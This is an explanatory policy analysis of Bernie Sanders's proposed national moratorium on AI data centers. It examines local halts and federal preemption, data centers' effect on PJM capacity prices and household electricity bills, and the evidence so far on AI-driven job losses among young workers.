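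When a city turns away new applications, a developer loses time and perhaps the money it paid for an option on some land. Sanders's bill would also stop half-built projects and limit hardware exports, which no city or state has the power to do.

A local halt can protect a town from a data center's noise or heavy water use, but not from the wider effects of AI. If Charlotte refuses a data center and a county in another state accepts it, offices in Charlotte will still be able to use the models it runs. A data center can also affect electricity costs outside the community that hosts it, because utilities and grid operators serve large regions. This is the best argument for acting nationally, but it supports national rules on electricity costs as much as a national halt.

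Some critics think moratoria are a poor tool at any level of government. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that communities need transparent information and that technology companies have a responsibility to provide it. The criticism is fair when a council lets a pause expire without writing any rules, but a pause can also give residents the bargaining power to get that information. A ban is not the only way to get concessions, however. St. Louis negotiated an agreement with a developer and obtained about $15 million in community benefits, along with targets for hiring, wages and transparency.

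### Could federal law void the halts?

No current federal law broadly overrides local moratoria. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot override them by itself, and the federal bill it calls for is supposed to leave most state limits on data centers in place. The Justice Department could challenge a state moratorium in court, but it would probably struggle if the state treated local and out-of-state developers alike and had ordinary environmental reasons for the pause.

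Congress could probably override the halts. Valid federal law prevails over conflicting state and local law, and the power over interstate commerce that might support Sanders's national ban might also support a national right to build. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 already limits local control over cell towers. Local governments still decide where towers go, but they may not prohibit wireless service altogether or take unreasonably long to decide on an application. A similar law for data centers might allow a six-month pause in Charlotte but void a permanent ban.

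A federal law overriding local decisions on data centers would be hard to pass after this year's local votes, and it would divide conservatives. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes singling out data centers for restrictions, but she told Route Fifty that decisions about them "are best handled by local communities". Her argument applies to a federal override as well as to Sanders's bill. Trump has so far relied on persuasion, telling mayors and governors that if he had the chance to get a big data center, "I would absolutely want it".

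Sanders's bill would not cancel local moratoriums, and its local consent requirement would let places that now lack the power to refuse data centers, such as towns in Virginia, do so. State governments may therefore be the more immediate threat to town moratoriums, since they can usually limit what towns regulate.

### What polls and ballot measures show

A Gallup poll in early March 2026 found that seven in ten people opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Gallup did the poll before Sanders introduced his bill and before most of this year's local halts.

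The poll asked about data centers in respondents' own area, so it did not measure support for a national moratorium. Someone who objects to a data center nearby may be happy for another state to have it, as people often are with power plants and landfills. Others might accept one nearby but want a national pause because they are worried about jobs. Opposition to a local project is therefore a poor guide to support for Sanders's bill, but it explains why members of Congress who reject the bill still want to be seen restraining the industry.

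On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They approved 27 that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them and defeated 13 that favored them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

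The 27 successful measures included five full bans and twelve partial ones, some of which apply only to large data centers. Only three were moratoria, each lasting six months and all in Maine, where the governor had vetoed the statewide halt in April. Grove City, Ohio, will require a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

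Of the 13 defeated measures, four were in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters refused to rezone residential land for industrial use. Seven others were nonbinding statements of support for data centers, so rejecting them did not stop any from being built. In Boulder City, Nevada, voters refused to allow data centers on one piece of land.

The margin of 40 to 1 overstates how uniform national opinion is, because a place is much more likely to hold such a vote if it already has a proposed data center and organized opponents. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures. Still, the votes took place in both Republican and Democratic states, and voters had also favored limits in all six local measures earlier in 2026. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) links the results to worries about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. Three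 more measures on prohibiting data centers were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

None of this shows that data centers changed how people voted for Congress. A voter in Ohio could support a local ban but choose a Senate candidate because of inflation or Trump. The Newsweek analysis of defeated lawmakers found only a correlation. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar districts with and without disputed projects, or ask the same voters about their choices before and after a project became an issue.

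## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

Sanders told CNN in December 2025 that data centers were raising electric bills. He was right about the largest US power grid, which PJM Interconnection operates for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. The claim is harder to support for the whole country, because from 2019 to 2024 inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest. Whether a data center raises or lowers its neighbors' bills depends mainly on whether the grid's power plants and lines have spare capacity, and on who pays for new ones.

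### How new demand reaches a bill

Even a data center that pays its own electricity bill in full can make power more expensive for everyone else. Grid operators such as PJM use the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need at a given time sets the wholesale price for all buyers. Large data centers run day and night, so they bring costlier plants into use more often. Energy made up 60 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025 and cost 51 percent more than the year before, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Fuel prices and the weather also affect energy costs, so data centers probably explain only part of the increase.

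PJM also runs a capacity market, which pays power plant owners to have their plants available in the future. It normally holds an auction three years ahead to buy enough capacity to meet the highest demand it forecasts, plus a reserve. Owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day, PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and every accepted plant gets the same price. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers. New plants take years to build, so a small rise in expected demand can push the price up sharply.

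Suppose a grid needs 100 megawatts of capacity at $30 per megawatt per day, and a data center adds 5 megawatts. If the price must rise to $100 to attract the extra supply, the data center pays $500 a day for its share. The other customers' cost rises from $3,000 to $10,000 a day, although they use no more power.

New power lines and substations affect bills more slowly. In May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that PJM's rules for sharing transmission costs would add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years. The office argued that the projects mainly serve data centers outside the state, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026). Particle News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM at FERC* puts the average for a residential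 customer at about $345, or a little under $3 a month. This is one side's estimate in a legal dispute, but by that estimate the new lines would cost a Maryland household much less than the recent rise in capacity prices.

### What PJM's capacity auctions cost a household

The capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day to $269.92 in a single auction, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report on the state of New Jersey's website. The new price took effect on June 1, 2025, so it had been affecting bills for almost seven months when Sanders spoke on CNN. Eleven days before the interview, PJM announced that a later auction had reached $333.44, the highest price federal regulators allowed. Data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 of the roughly 5,250 megawatts PJM had added to its peak demand forecast since the previous auction, according to the Southern Maryland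 Chronicle's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025).

A household's daily capacity cost is the auction price multiplied by its share of peak demand. If that share is 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.0025 megawatts, the first price jump of $241 per megawatt-day would add about 60 cents a day, or $18.33 a month. That would raise a $150 monthly bill by 12 percent. The result is plausible, because Utility Dive reported at the time that customers of some utilities could expect increases of 10 to 20 percent.

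Data centers caused part of that increase. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates their share by recalculating each auction without the demand from existing and expected data centers. In July 2026 its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

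| Year starting June 1 | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Part due to data centers | Monthly cost at 2.5 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | $2.20 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | $20.53 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | $25.03 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | $25.36 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | $24.71 |

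Applying the monitor's 63 percent estimate to the household's $20.53 puts data centers' share at about $13 for the year that began in June 2025. The true figure is somewhat lower because the estimate includes what data centers pay for their own capacity.

The example's 2.5 kilowatts is an assumption, and a large house with electric heating or air conditioning could easily use twice as much at the peak. Many customers are also partly shielded from the auction price. Power Magazine notes that the $16.4 billion from the latest auction is not the total cost to customers, because the auction price doesn't apply to power that utilities generate themselves or buy under separate contracts. The example also leaves out the cost of energy and power lines, and it doesn't apply in parts of the country without a capacity auction.

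Data centers' falling share in the table does not mean that they matter less each year, because a price cap limits how much they can raise the price. The cap grew out of an agreement between PJM and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, and the monitor estimates that it saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive. Once the price reaches the cap, more data centers leave the grid short of capacity instead. The December 2025 auction fell 6,623 megawatts short of what PJM needed for reliability.

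### Are data centers or PJM's rules to blame?

The monitor accepts that supply and demand in PJM would eventually have tightened without data centers, but argues in a comment quoted by RTO Insider that this would have happened slowly, leaving "more time to permit market reactions". A weakness of its method is that it removes the data centers but leaves the power plants' offers unchanged, although some owners might have closed old plants sooner if they had expected less demand.

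SemiAnalysis' *12B of US ratepayers money wasted* puts more of the blame on PJM. The firm, which sells energy forecasts, rebuilt PJM's model for deciding how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in the original cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. It also criticizes the auction's design and PJM's governance. State consumer advocates had similarly complained after the first price jump that PJM treated growing demand and slow construction as "facts of nature" although it had tools to manage them.

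Both explanations can be right. The monitor estimated what the auctions would have cost under the same rules without data centers, while SemiAnalysis estimated what they would have cost with data centers and a better model. A badly designed auction raises the cost of meeting the same new demand, so the two estimates may overlap and should not be added together. If SemiAnalysis is right, PJM could save customers a lot of money without stopping any data center construction.

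Capacity also made up only about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reported in August that total wholesale costs so far that year had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion. Data centers' 9 percent share comes to about $5.1 billion, while the increase was about $17.9 billion. Even if that entire share had been new in 2026, it would explain less than a third of the increase. Sanders's claim therefore holds for PJM, but data centers don't account for the whole increase in a household's bill there.

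### How a large customer can lower bills

Much of a utility's spending goes toward its lines, substations and past loans, and these costs hardly change with the amount of electricity it sells. If a new customer buys a lot of electricity and needs little new equipment, it covers part of these costs and other customers can pay less.

For example, a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year has to recover 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility builds nothing new, that amount falls to 8.3 cents. If serving the data center adds $300 million a year in costs that all customers share, it rises to 10.8 cents. It stays at 10 cents if the added costs are $200 million a year.

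Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growth in electricity use had mostly lowered prices in recent years. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, they compared price trends across states and used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. States where electricity use grew most from 2019 to 2024 had falling prices after inflation, and prices generally rose where use shrank, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. The effect of demand growth was among the most stable results in the analysis.

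This is good evidence against the idea that new demand always raises prices. It also undercuts the claim in Food & Water Watch's letter to Congress that data centers caused most of the recent rise in rates. If data centers had been the main cause nationally, prices should have risen fastest in the states where demand grew most, but they did the opposite.

The study is weaker evidence about household bills today. It covers all growth in electricity use, including factories and electric heating as well as data centers. Causation may partly run the other way, since companies that use a lot of power look for states where it is cheap. A state's average price can also fall because more of its electricity goes to large customers on low rates, even if no household pays less. The data end in 2024, before PJM's first big increase in capacity prices reached customers.

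Many grids had spare capacity in the years the study covers, but PJM now expects its summer peak to grow 17 percent in four years, from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts in 2030. PJM's latest auction secured only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, while the forecast peak rose by about 2,000 megawatts. Under those conditions, a new data center is much more likely to raise bills than to lower them.

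### Paying for data centers that may never open

PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, so customers can pay for capacity to supply data centers that don't exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, and $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If some of them never open, households will have helped pay for unneeded capacity.

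Forecasts of data center power demand are unreliable because companies ask several utilities for power while they look for a site, and local opponents have stopped some projects. PJM planned to buy an extra 6,800 megawatts to fill its shortfall. By November 2026, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought it might buy as little as 630 megawatts because utilities had cut their forecasts for very large customers, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

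PJM plans to hold its next capacity auction on December 9, 2026. State consumer advocates and the market monitor warned in November that the auction could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). PJM's board refused to postpone it. Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC to order a delay and a separate auction for data centers (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026).

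PJM replied that uncertainty about data centers was no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts. That is hard to accept when the planned extra purchase could shrink by more than 90 percent in a few months. PJM's argument about reliability is better. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, warned that leaving data centers out could mean buying too little power, and that everyone on the grid would face the shortage if they did open.

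### The pledge to pay

In January 2026, Trump demanded that technology firms "pay their own way". That month his National Energy Dominance Council intervened in PJM to make companies building data centers pay for the power and equipment they needed "whether they use it or not", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Trump previewed the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, and seven large technology companies signed it on March 4.

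The companies promised to build, bring or buy the new generation their data centers need and to pay for all the necessary grid upgrades. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the terms, they also said they would negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates even if they used less electricity than planned. As written, these terms cover most of the ways a data center can shift costs to other customers. The promise to pay for unused power is especially useful because it covers data centers that open late or never reach full size.

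But the pledge doesn't legally bind the companies. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as a voluntary industry commitment in place of new requirements set by law. Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls the commitments national policy, but it gives customers whose bills go up no obvious way to make a company pay. Developers that build data centers for other companies, such as Related Digital in Saline Township, did not sign.

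There seems to be no public accounting of what the companies have paid or how much customers have saved. In the first PJM auction after the pledge, the capacity price fell by only 2.5 percent, from $333.44 to $325. The companies had only a few months to arrange new power plants before that auction, so it isn't a fair test of their good faith. Bowring raised a more serious criticism, telling Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules because their demand raises the auction price for everyone, even when they pay all they owe.

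### Special rates, private power plants and a separate auction

State regulators can protect other customers from some costs by setting a separate rate for very large users. Such a rate typically requires a data center to commit for many years and pay for a minimum amount of power each month. Other customers then don't have to pay for its substation if it closes early or uses half the power it requested.

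But a special rate does little about the capacity price. In the 100-megawatt example above, the data center already paid its full $500 a day, and its neighbors still paid $7,000 more. A regulator could charge the data center extra and return the money to households, but would have to work out how much of the price rise it had caused. A state also can't charge a data center in another state, even though both states share PJM's auction price.

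In *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026), Monitoring Analytics recommends that data centers bring their own new generation, with a separate auction for those that don't. Bowring wants that auction to use 15-year contracts. The main auction would then buy capacity only for everyone else, and households would no longer pay for mistaken forecasts of data center growth. The monitor has acknowledged, in an analysis reported by the American Public Power Association, that requiring new data centers to bring their own power would not undo the effect of existing ones.

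The companies might also gain from supplying their own power, because their data centers wouldn't have to depend on a grid that is short of it. But new plants are slow to build, so a rule that required them would delay many projects, as the GRID Act would.

Regulators have moved slowly toward these solutions. In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM to justify some of its rules, but the Maryland Office of People's Counsel argued that the order would still leave households paying for power lines that serve data centers (*OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order*). When PJM proposed its extra purchase in August, it said the plan's success depended on states protecting their customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In September FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay,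 and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

### Would a halt protect customers?

A national moratorium would probably reduce future capacity prices in PJM. Data centers that don't exist yet account for nearly all of the cost that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, and PJM would have little reason to buy capacity for buildings that the law forbade. A halt would also give power plant developers time to catch up.

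The savings would come slowly, though. PJM has already held its main auctions for every year through May 2029, so a halt now would have only a limited effect on capacity charges before then. Existing data centers would also keep using power. A halt with no end date could discourage investment in new power plants. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* finds that uncertainty about data center growth already makes such investment unattractive. In states with spare capacity, households could lose the chance to share fixed costs with a large new customer.

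Sanders dismissed voluntary assurances when he launched his bill in March, and events since then have strengthened his case. The Senate has blocked the one bill on data center electricity costs that passed the House, and PJM has postponed its extra purchase. PJM's next main auction will again put households and data centers in the same market unless FERC intervenes. Customers keep paying while officials argue about the rules. Under a moratorium, the companies would bear the cost of the delay, giving them a strong reason to help settle the dispute.

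That is a good argument for stopping new connections in PJM until data centers have their own supply or auction, but a weaker one for the Moratorium Act, which would also halt construction in places with spare power.

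## Are the predicted job losses happening, and what would a pause cost?

Sanders has emphasized jobs more than electricity bills. Economists who studied data from 2026 found no mass job losses from AI, but they found that employers in the United States and France were hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to it, those with many tasks that AI can do or speed up. It is uncertain how much of that decline AI caused. Halting construction would do little about the decline directly, because the data centers that were running while hiring fell would keep running. It would also mean fewer construction jobs and less local tax revenue, and it might slow the whole economy.

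### What the executives predicted

Sanders relies heavily on forecasts by business leaders. The forecasts below come from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, a report that his Senate HELP Committee staff released on October 6, 2025, and from the bill he introduced in March 2026.

| Who | When | What AI would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | Leave "probably none of us" with a job | None |
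| Elon Musk | By December 2025 | Replace "all jobs", together with robots | None |
| Bill Gates | By October 2025 | Make humans unnecessary "for most things", such as manufacturing, deliveries and farming | About ten years |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Possibly eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent | One to five years |
| Jim Farley (Ford) | June 2025 | Eliminate half of US white-collar jobs | About ten years |
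| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | By March 2026 | Fully automate most white-collar work | 12 to 18 months |

Most of these forecasts are hard to check. Musk gave no date, so no employment figure could prove him wrong. Amodei's is the easiest to test, because the government publishes an unemployment rate every month and his five-year window ends in May 2030. Suleyman's deadline is earlier, September 2027 at the latest.

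Sanders has sometimes made the predictions sound firmer. His staff wrote that, in Farley's view, AI "could" eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but the bill uses "will". The bill also refers to Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. In a 2026 opinion piece, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), he described Jeff Bezos as "not content with replacing" those workers, which could make readers think robots had already replaced them.

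Companies' statements to investors about their own staffing are better evidence, because their managers can carry out the plans. JPMorgan Chase expected its operations headcount to fall by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. Amazon's chief executive expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce within a few years. But the Senate staff listed such statements next to layoffs that may have had other causes, including 27,000 at Amazon since 2022. UnitedHealth had also told investors that AI would direct over half of its calls "to the best resource", but the staff left out those last words, which makes it sound as though AI would handle the calls rather than route them.

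### How Sanders's staff arrived at 97 million jobs

The report's best-known number, nearly 100 million US jobs lost in ten years, came from ChatGPT. The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET, a government-sponsored database of what people do at work. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether AI or other machines could do each task within ten years. It could answer not at all, with a human in the loop, partly, or fully.

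The staff then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results to get 97 million.

Suppose 100,000 people do a job with two core tasks, worth two points each, and one supplemental task, worth one point. If the model rates one core task and the supplemental task as fully automatable, the job scores three out of five, or 60 percent. If that score converts directly into job losses, 60,000 people lose their jobs. In describing their method, the staff didn't explain how they actually converted scores into job losses.

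The ratings are a language model's guesses about the next decade, which is one reason to distrust the total. A bigger problem is that automating tasks doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs. The total includes about 1.3 million registered nurses, for example, but a hospital that automated its nurses' paperwork might keep all of them and give patients more attention. The method also doesn't account for new jobs or for whether a machine would cost less than the person it replaced.

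The staff acknowledged much of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the estimate "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The estimate is a useful warning about what would happen if employers automated everything they could, but it is not a measurement, and Sanders's case would be stronger without it.

The report contains better evidence about the past. It cites researchers at MIT and Boston University who found that automation destroyed jobs faster than new ones appeared between 1987 and 2016. This finding is a good reply to Sundar Pichai's assurance that AI will create new opportunities, because it shows that new jobs don't always make up for the old ones, but it doesn't show how AI will affect employment.

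### Why 11.7 percent is not a count of lost jobs

On CNN in December 2025, Jake Tapper introduced Sanders by saying that, according to an MIT study, AI could replace a tenth of the US workforce "right now". He was apparently referring to *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The paper's figure of 11.7 percent is a share of wages, about $1.2 trillion a year, paid for skills that AI tools can technically perform.

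Chopra and colleagues compared more than 13,000 AI tools with the skills that 151 million American workers use in 923 occupations. They treated a skill as automatable if AI had demonstrated it in at least one setting. They weighted each skill by how important and common it was and how far AI could automate it. The result is an upper limit on what the tools of 2025 could do, and AI has improved since then.

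For example, an office might employ 100 analysts at $50,000 each, for $5 million in total wages. If AI can perform skills worth 12 percent of those wages, the exposed work is worth $600,000. The employer might cut 12 jobs, or keep everyone and produce more reports, or find that checking the AI's work takes as long as doing the work without AI. The index would be 12 percent in all three cases.

Chopra and colleagues compare the index to a map of earthquake zones and warn that it does not predict job losses or how quickly companies will adopt AI. For example, they do not expect financial analysts to disappear, although AI can do much of their document processing.

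The Senate staff's figure of 97 million jobs would equal about 64 percent of the 151 million workers in the index. It differs so much from the index's own figure mainly because Chopra and colleagues counted what existing software could do and left out robots, while the staff asked about every kind of machine over the next ten years. Neither group measured how many people had lost their jobs.

### What payroll records show

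The best evidence of an effect so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP. The researchers followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month, and divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

They found no widespread job displacement. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

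Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose about 10 percent in the other three. That left 89 young workers in the exposed jobs for every 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. This 19 percent gap is the study's headline figure, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

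Nearly half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and young people's total employment in the sample was only about 2 percent lower than in November 2022. The gap therefore does not mean that AI eliminated almost a fifth of young people's jobs. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young workers, with little sign of a rise in departures.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI is contributing to the fall in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in different kinds of work. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users have Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more as a helper. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations.

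But they don't claim to have measured AI's effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the study, notes that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. The gap also shrinks when they account for education. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment would hide part of AI's effect. The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

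Other researchers have reported similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The brief dates the declines from 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so at least the first part probably had another cause.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but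 there was still no significant increase in 2026.

This result and the Stanford one can both be true. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a restaurant counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can stay level while good first jobs disappear. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, as worrying that graduates' unemployment could be the highest in years, but this result does count against that prediction.

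### France and Canada

French data show much the same pattern as the Stanford study. In the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published on October 8, 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Their data cover more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

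There were fewer hires, but fewer contracts ended as well, and firms that reported using AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. A firm that used to lose and replace ten people a year, and now loses and replaces five, has the same number of staff but half as many openings. This makes it harder to find a first job, even though nobody has been laid off. The figures don't establish that AI caused the change, and because they cover permanent contracts, they could miss young people whom employers hired temporarily instead.

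Canadian data offer less support for Sanders. A Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Overall growth can hide losses among the youngest workers, as the Stanford data show. The Bank of Canada also sees no broad change in the labor market, but thinks finding work in the most exposed occupations may be harder than it was in 2019.

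Young Canadians have also had trouble finding work for reasons besides AI. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labor market, shows that vacancies have fallen especially sharply in the entry-level jobs where young people are concentrated, such as cashier and shelf stocker. Its explanations include employers' reluctance to hire and higher productivity in the industries that employ young people.

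The data also lag behind the technology. The Canadian study stops in December 2025, the payroll records in June 2026 and the graduate survey in August. AI models improved quickly throughout 2026, and employers need time to reorganize work around them. The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that mass job losses have already happened, but it can't rule them out for 2027 or 2028.

### Would stopping construction protect workers?

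Existing data centers would keep running during a halt, so employers could keep using the AI they already have. An office that stopped hiring junior accountants because software does their work would have no reason to resume hiring them.

A halt could still slow the spread of automation by limiting the supply of computing power. Having AI do a full day's work takes far more computing than having it answer a few questions, so automating millions of office jobs would probably require many new data centers. If Congress stopped construction while demand kept growing, AI companies would have to raise prices or ration access, and some employers would find it cheaper to employ a person than to use AI.

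It is hard to predict which workers a halt would help. Companies would use scarce computing power where it earned the most, and an employer trying to save a $60,000 salary can pay more than a student who wants help with homework. A halt might therefore make AI too expensive for casual users long before it became too expensive to use in place of an accountant. It would do even less for fast-food workers and warehouse laborers, who are near the top of the Senate staff's list, because replacing them depends largely on robots and other on-site machines.

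Most of the protection would have to come from the policies on job displacement that the bill requires but doesn't describe. Sanders's staff listed many such policies in October 2025, and Congress could pass any of them without stopping data center construction.

### Sanders's other remedies for job losses

Sanders's main proposal is a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Schor (2025), a sociologist at Boston College, recommended it to his committee three days after the staff report came out. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 32 for the same weekly pay costs 25 percent more per hour. If AI makes that person 25 percent more productive, the employer gets the same work for the same money, and the worker gets an extra day off.

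A 32-hour week could also create openings. A business that needs 400 hours of work a week employs ten people at 40 hours each, but would need 12 or 13 at 32 hours. The shorter week would be harder to manage where AI doesn't help much. A home care agency would have to pay more for the same number of hours with its clients, and might raise prices or provide less care. The policy is meant to soften the effects of automation, but by raising hourly costs it could lead employers to automate sooner.

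Several other proposals would share the profits from AI. The Senate HELP Committee staff wanted large companies to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock over ten years and let them elect at least 45 percent of the board. They also recommended a "robot tax" and an end to tax breaks that favor machines over employees, which they thought would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. In June 2026, NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* discussed Sanders's more recent idea of a public stake in the country's largest AI companies.

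The staff also proposed better unemployment insurance, layoff notices that cover more workers, and severance paid in stock for people who lose their jobs to AI. These measures would matter a lot if Amodei turned out to be right. They fit the current evidence poorly, because employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off, and severance doesn't help young people who are never hired. A tax on automation or a subsidy for hiring beginners would better address the problem the Stanford economists found.

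Some workers have won protection through their unions. The report cites port workers on both coasts whose contracts limit job losses from automation, and video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, who negotiated rules on how the company may use AI. These agreements cover only a small part of the workforce, and fewer than one in ten American workers belong to a union.

### What a halt would cost

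Official estimates of the cost of a national halt are hard to find, but individual projects give some idea. Supporters of the 1.4-gigawatt Saline Township data center expected it to create more than 2,500 construction jobs. At that rate, the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027 would create about 68,000. This figure is very rough because it relies on one project's promises and leaves out workers who make turbines, transformers and other equipment.

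Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana costs at least $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 38 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, a little over 1 percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. The total would be higher if Meta's figure leaves out some of the chips. But the effect on US output would be smaller than the spending, because much of the computing equipment companies buy is made abroad.

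Local losses could be much more serious. Related Digital promised Saline Township tax revenue worth about $730 a year per resident, not counting the money for local schools. A township that had already budgeted for that money would have to cut spending or raise other taxes. Places that gave up most of the tax to attract a data center would have less to lose.

The economic harm also depends on how long the pause lasts. A one-year pause would postpone much of the construction, and many electricians and pipefitters could find other work, perhaps on housing or power plants. It would be harder on specialized suppliers and on towns with a half-finished site. The Moratorium Act has no end date, so a contractor wouldn't know whether to keep a crew together for six months or let everyone go.

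### The recession question

In late November 2026, an interviewer on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* asked Sanders whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers "tomorrow" would put the United States into an immediate recession. In *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Sanders as replying that "maybe they should have thought about that" before investing so much in a technology whose own leaders don't know where it is going and think it could be very dangerous. Sanders said he was "more than aware" of AI's significant effect on the American economy and added, "Reap what you sow."

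Some headlines went further than Sanders's quoted words. Tangermann's article for Futurism, a technology news site, appeared under a headline in which Sanders wants to stop data centers "even if it causes a brutal recession". Bolt (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, was titled *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*. In the words that Tangermann quotes, Sanders accepted that the economy depends heavily on AI, but he did not say that a halt would cause a recession or that one would be acceptable. He didn't dispute the prediction of a recession either, so it was easy to read his answer as agreement.

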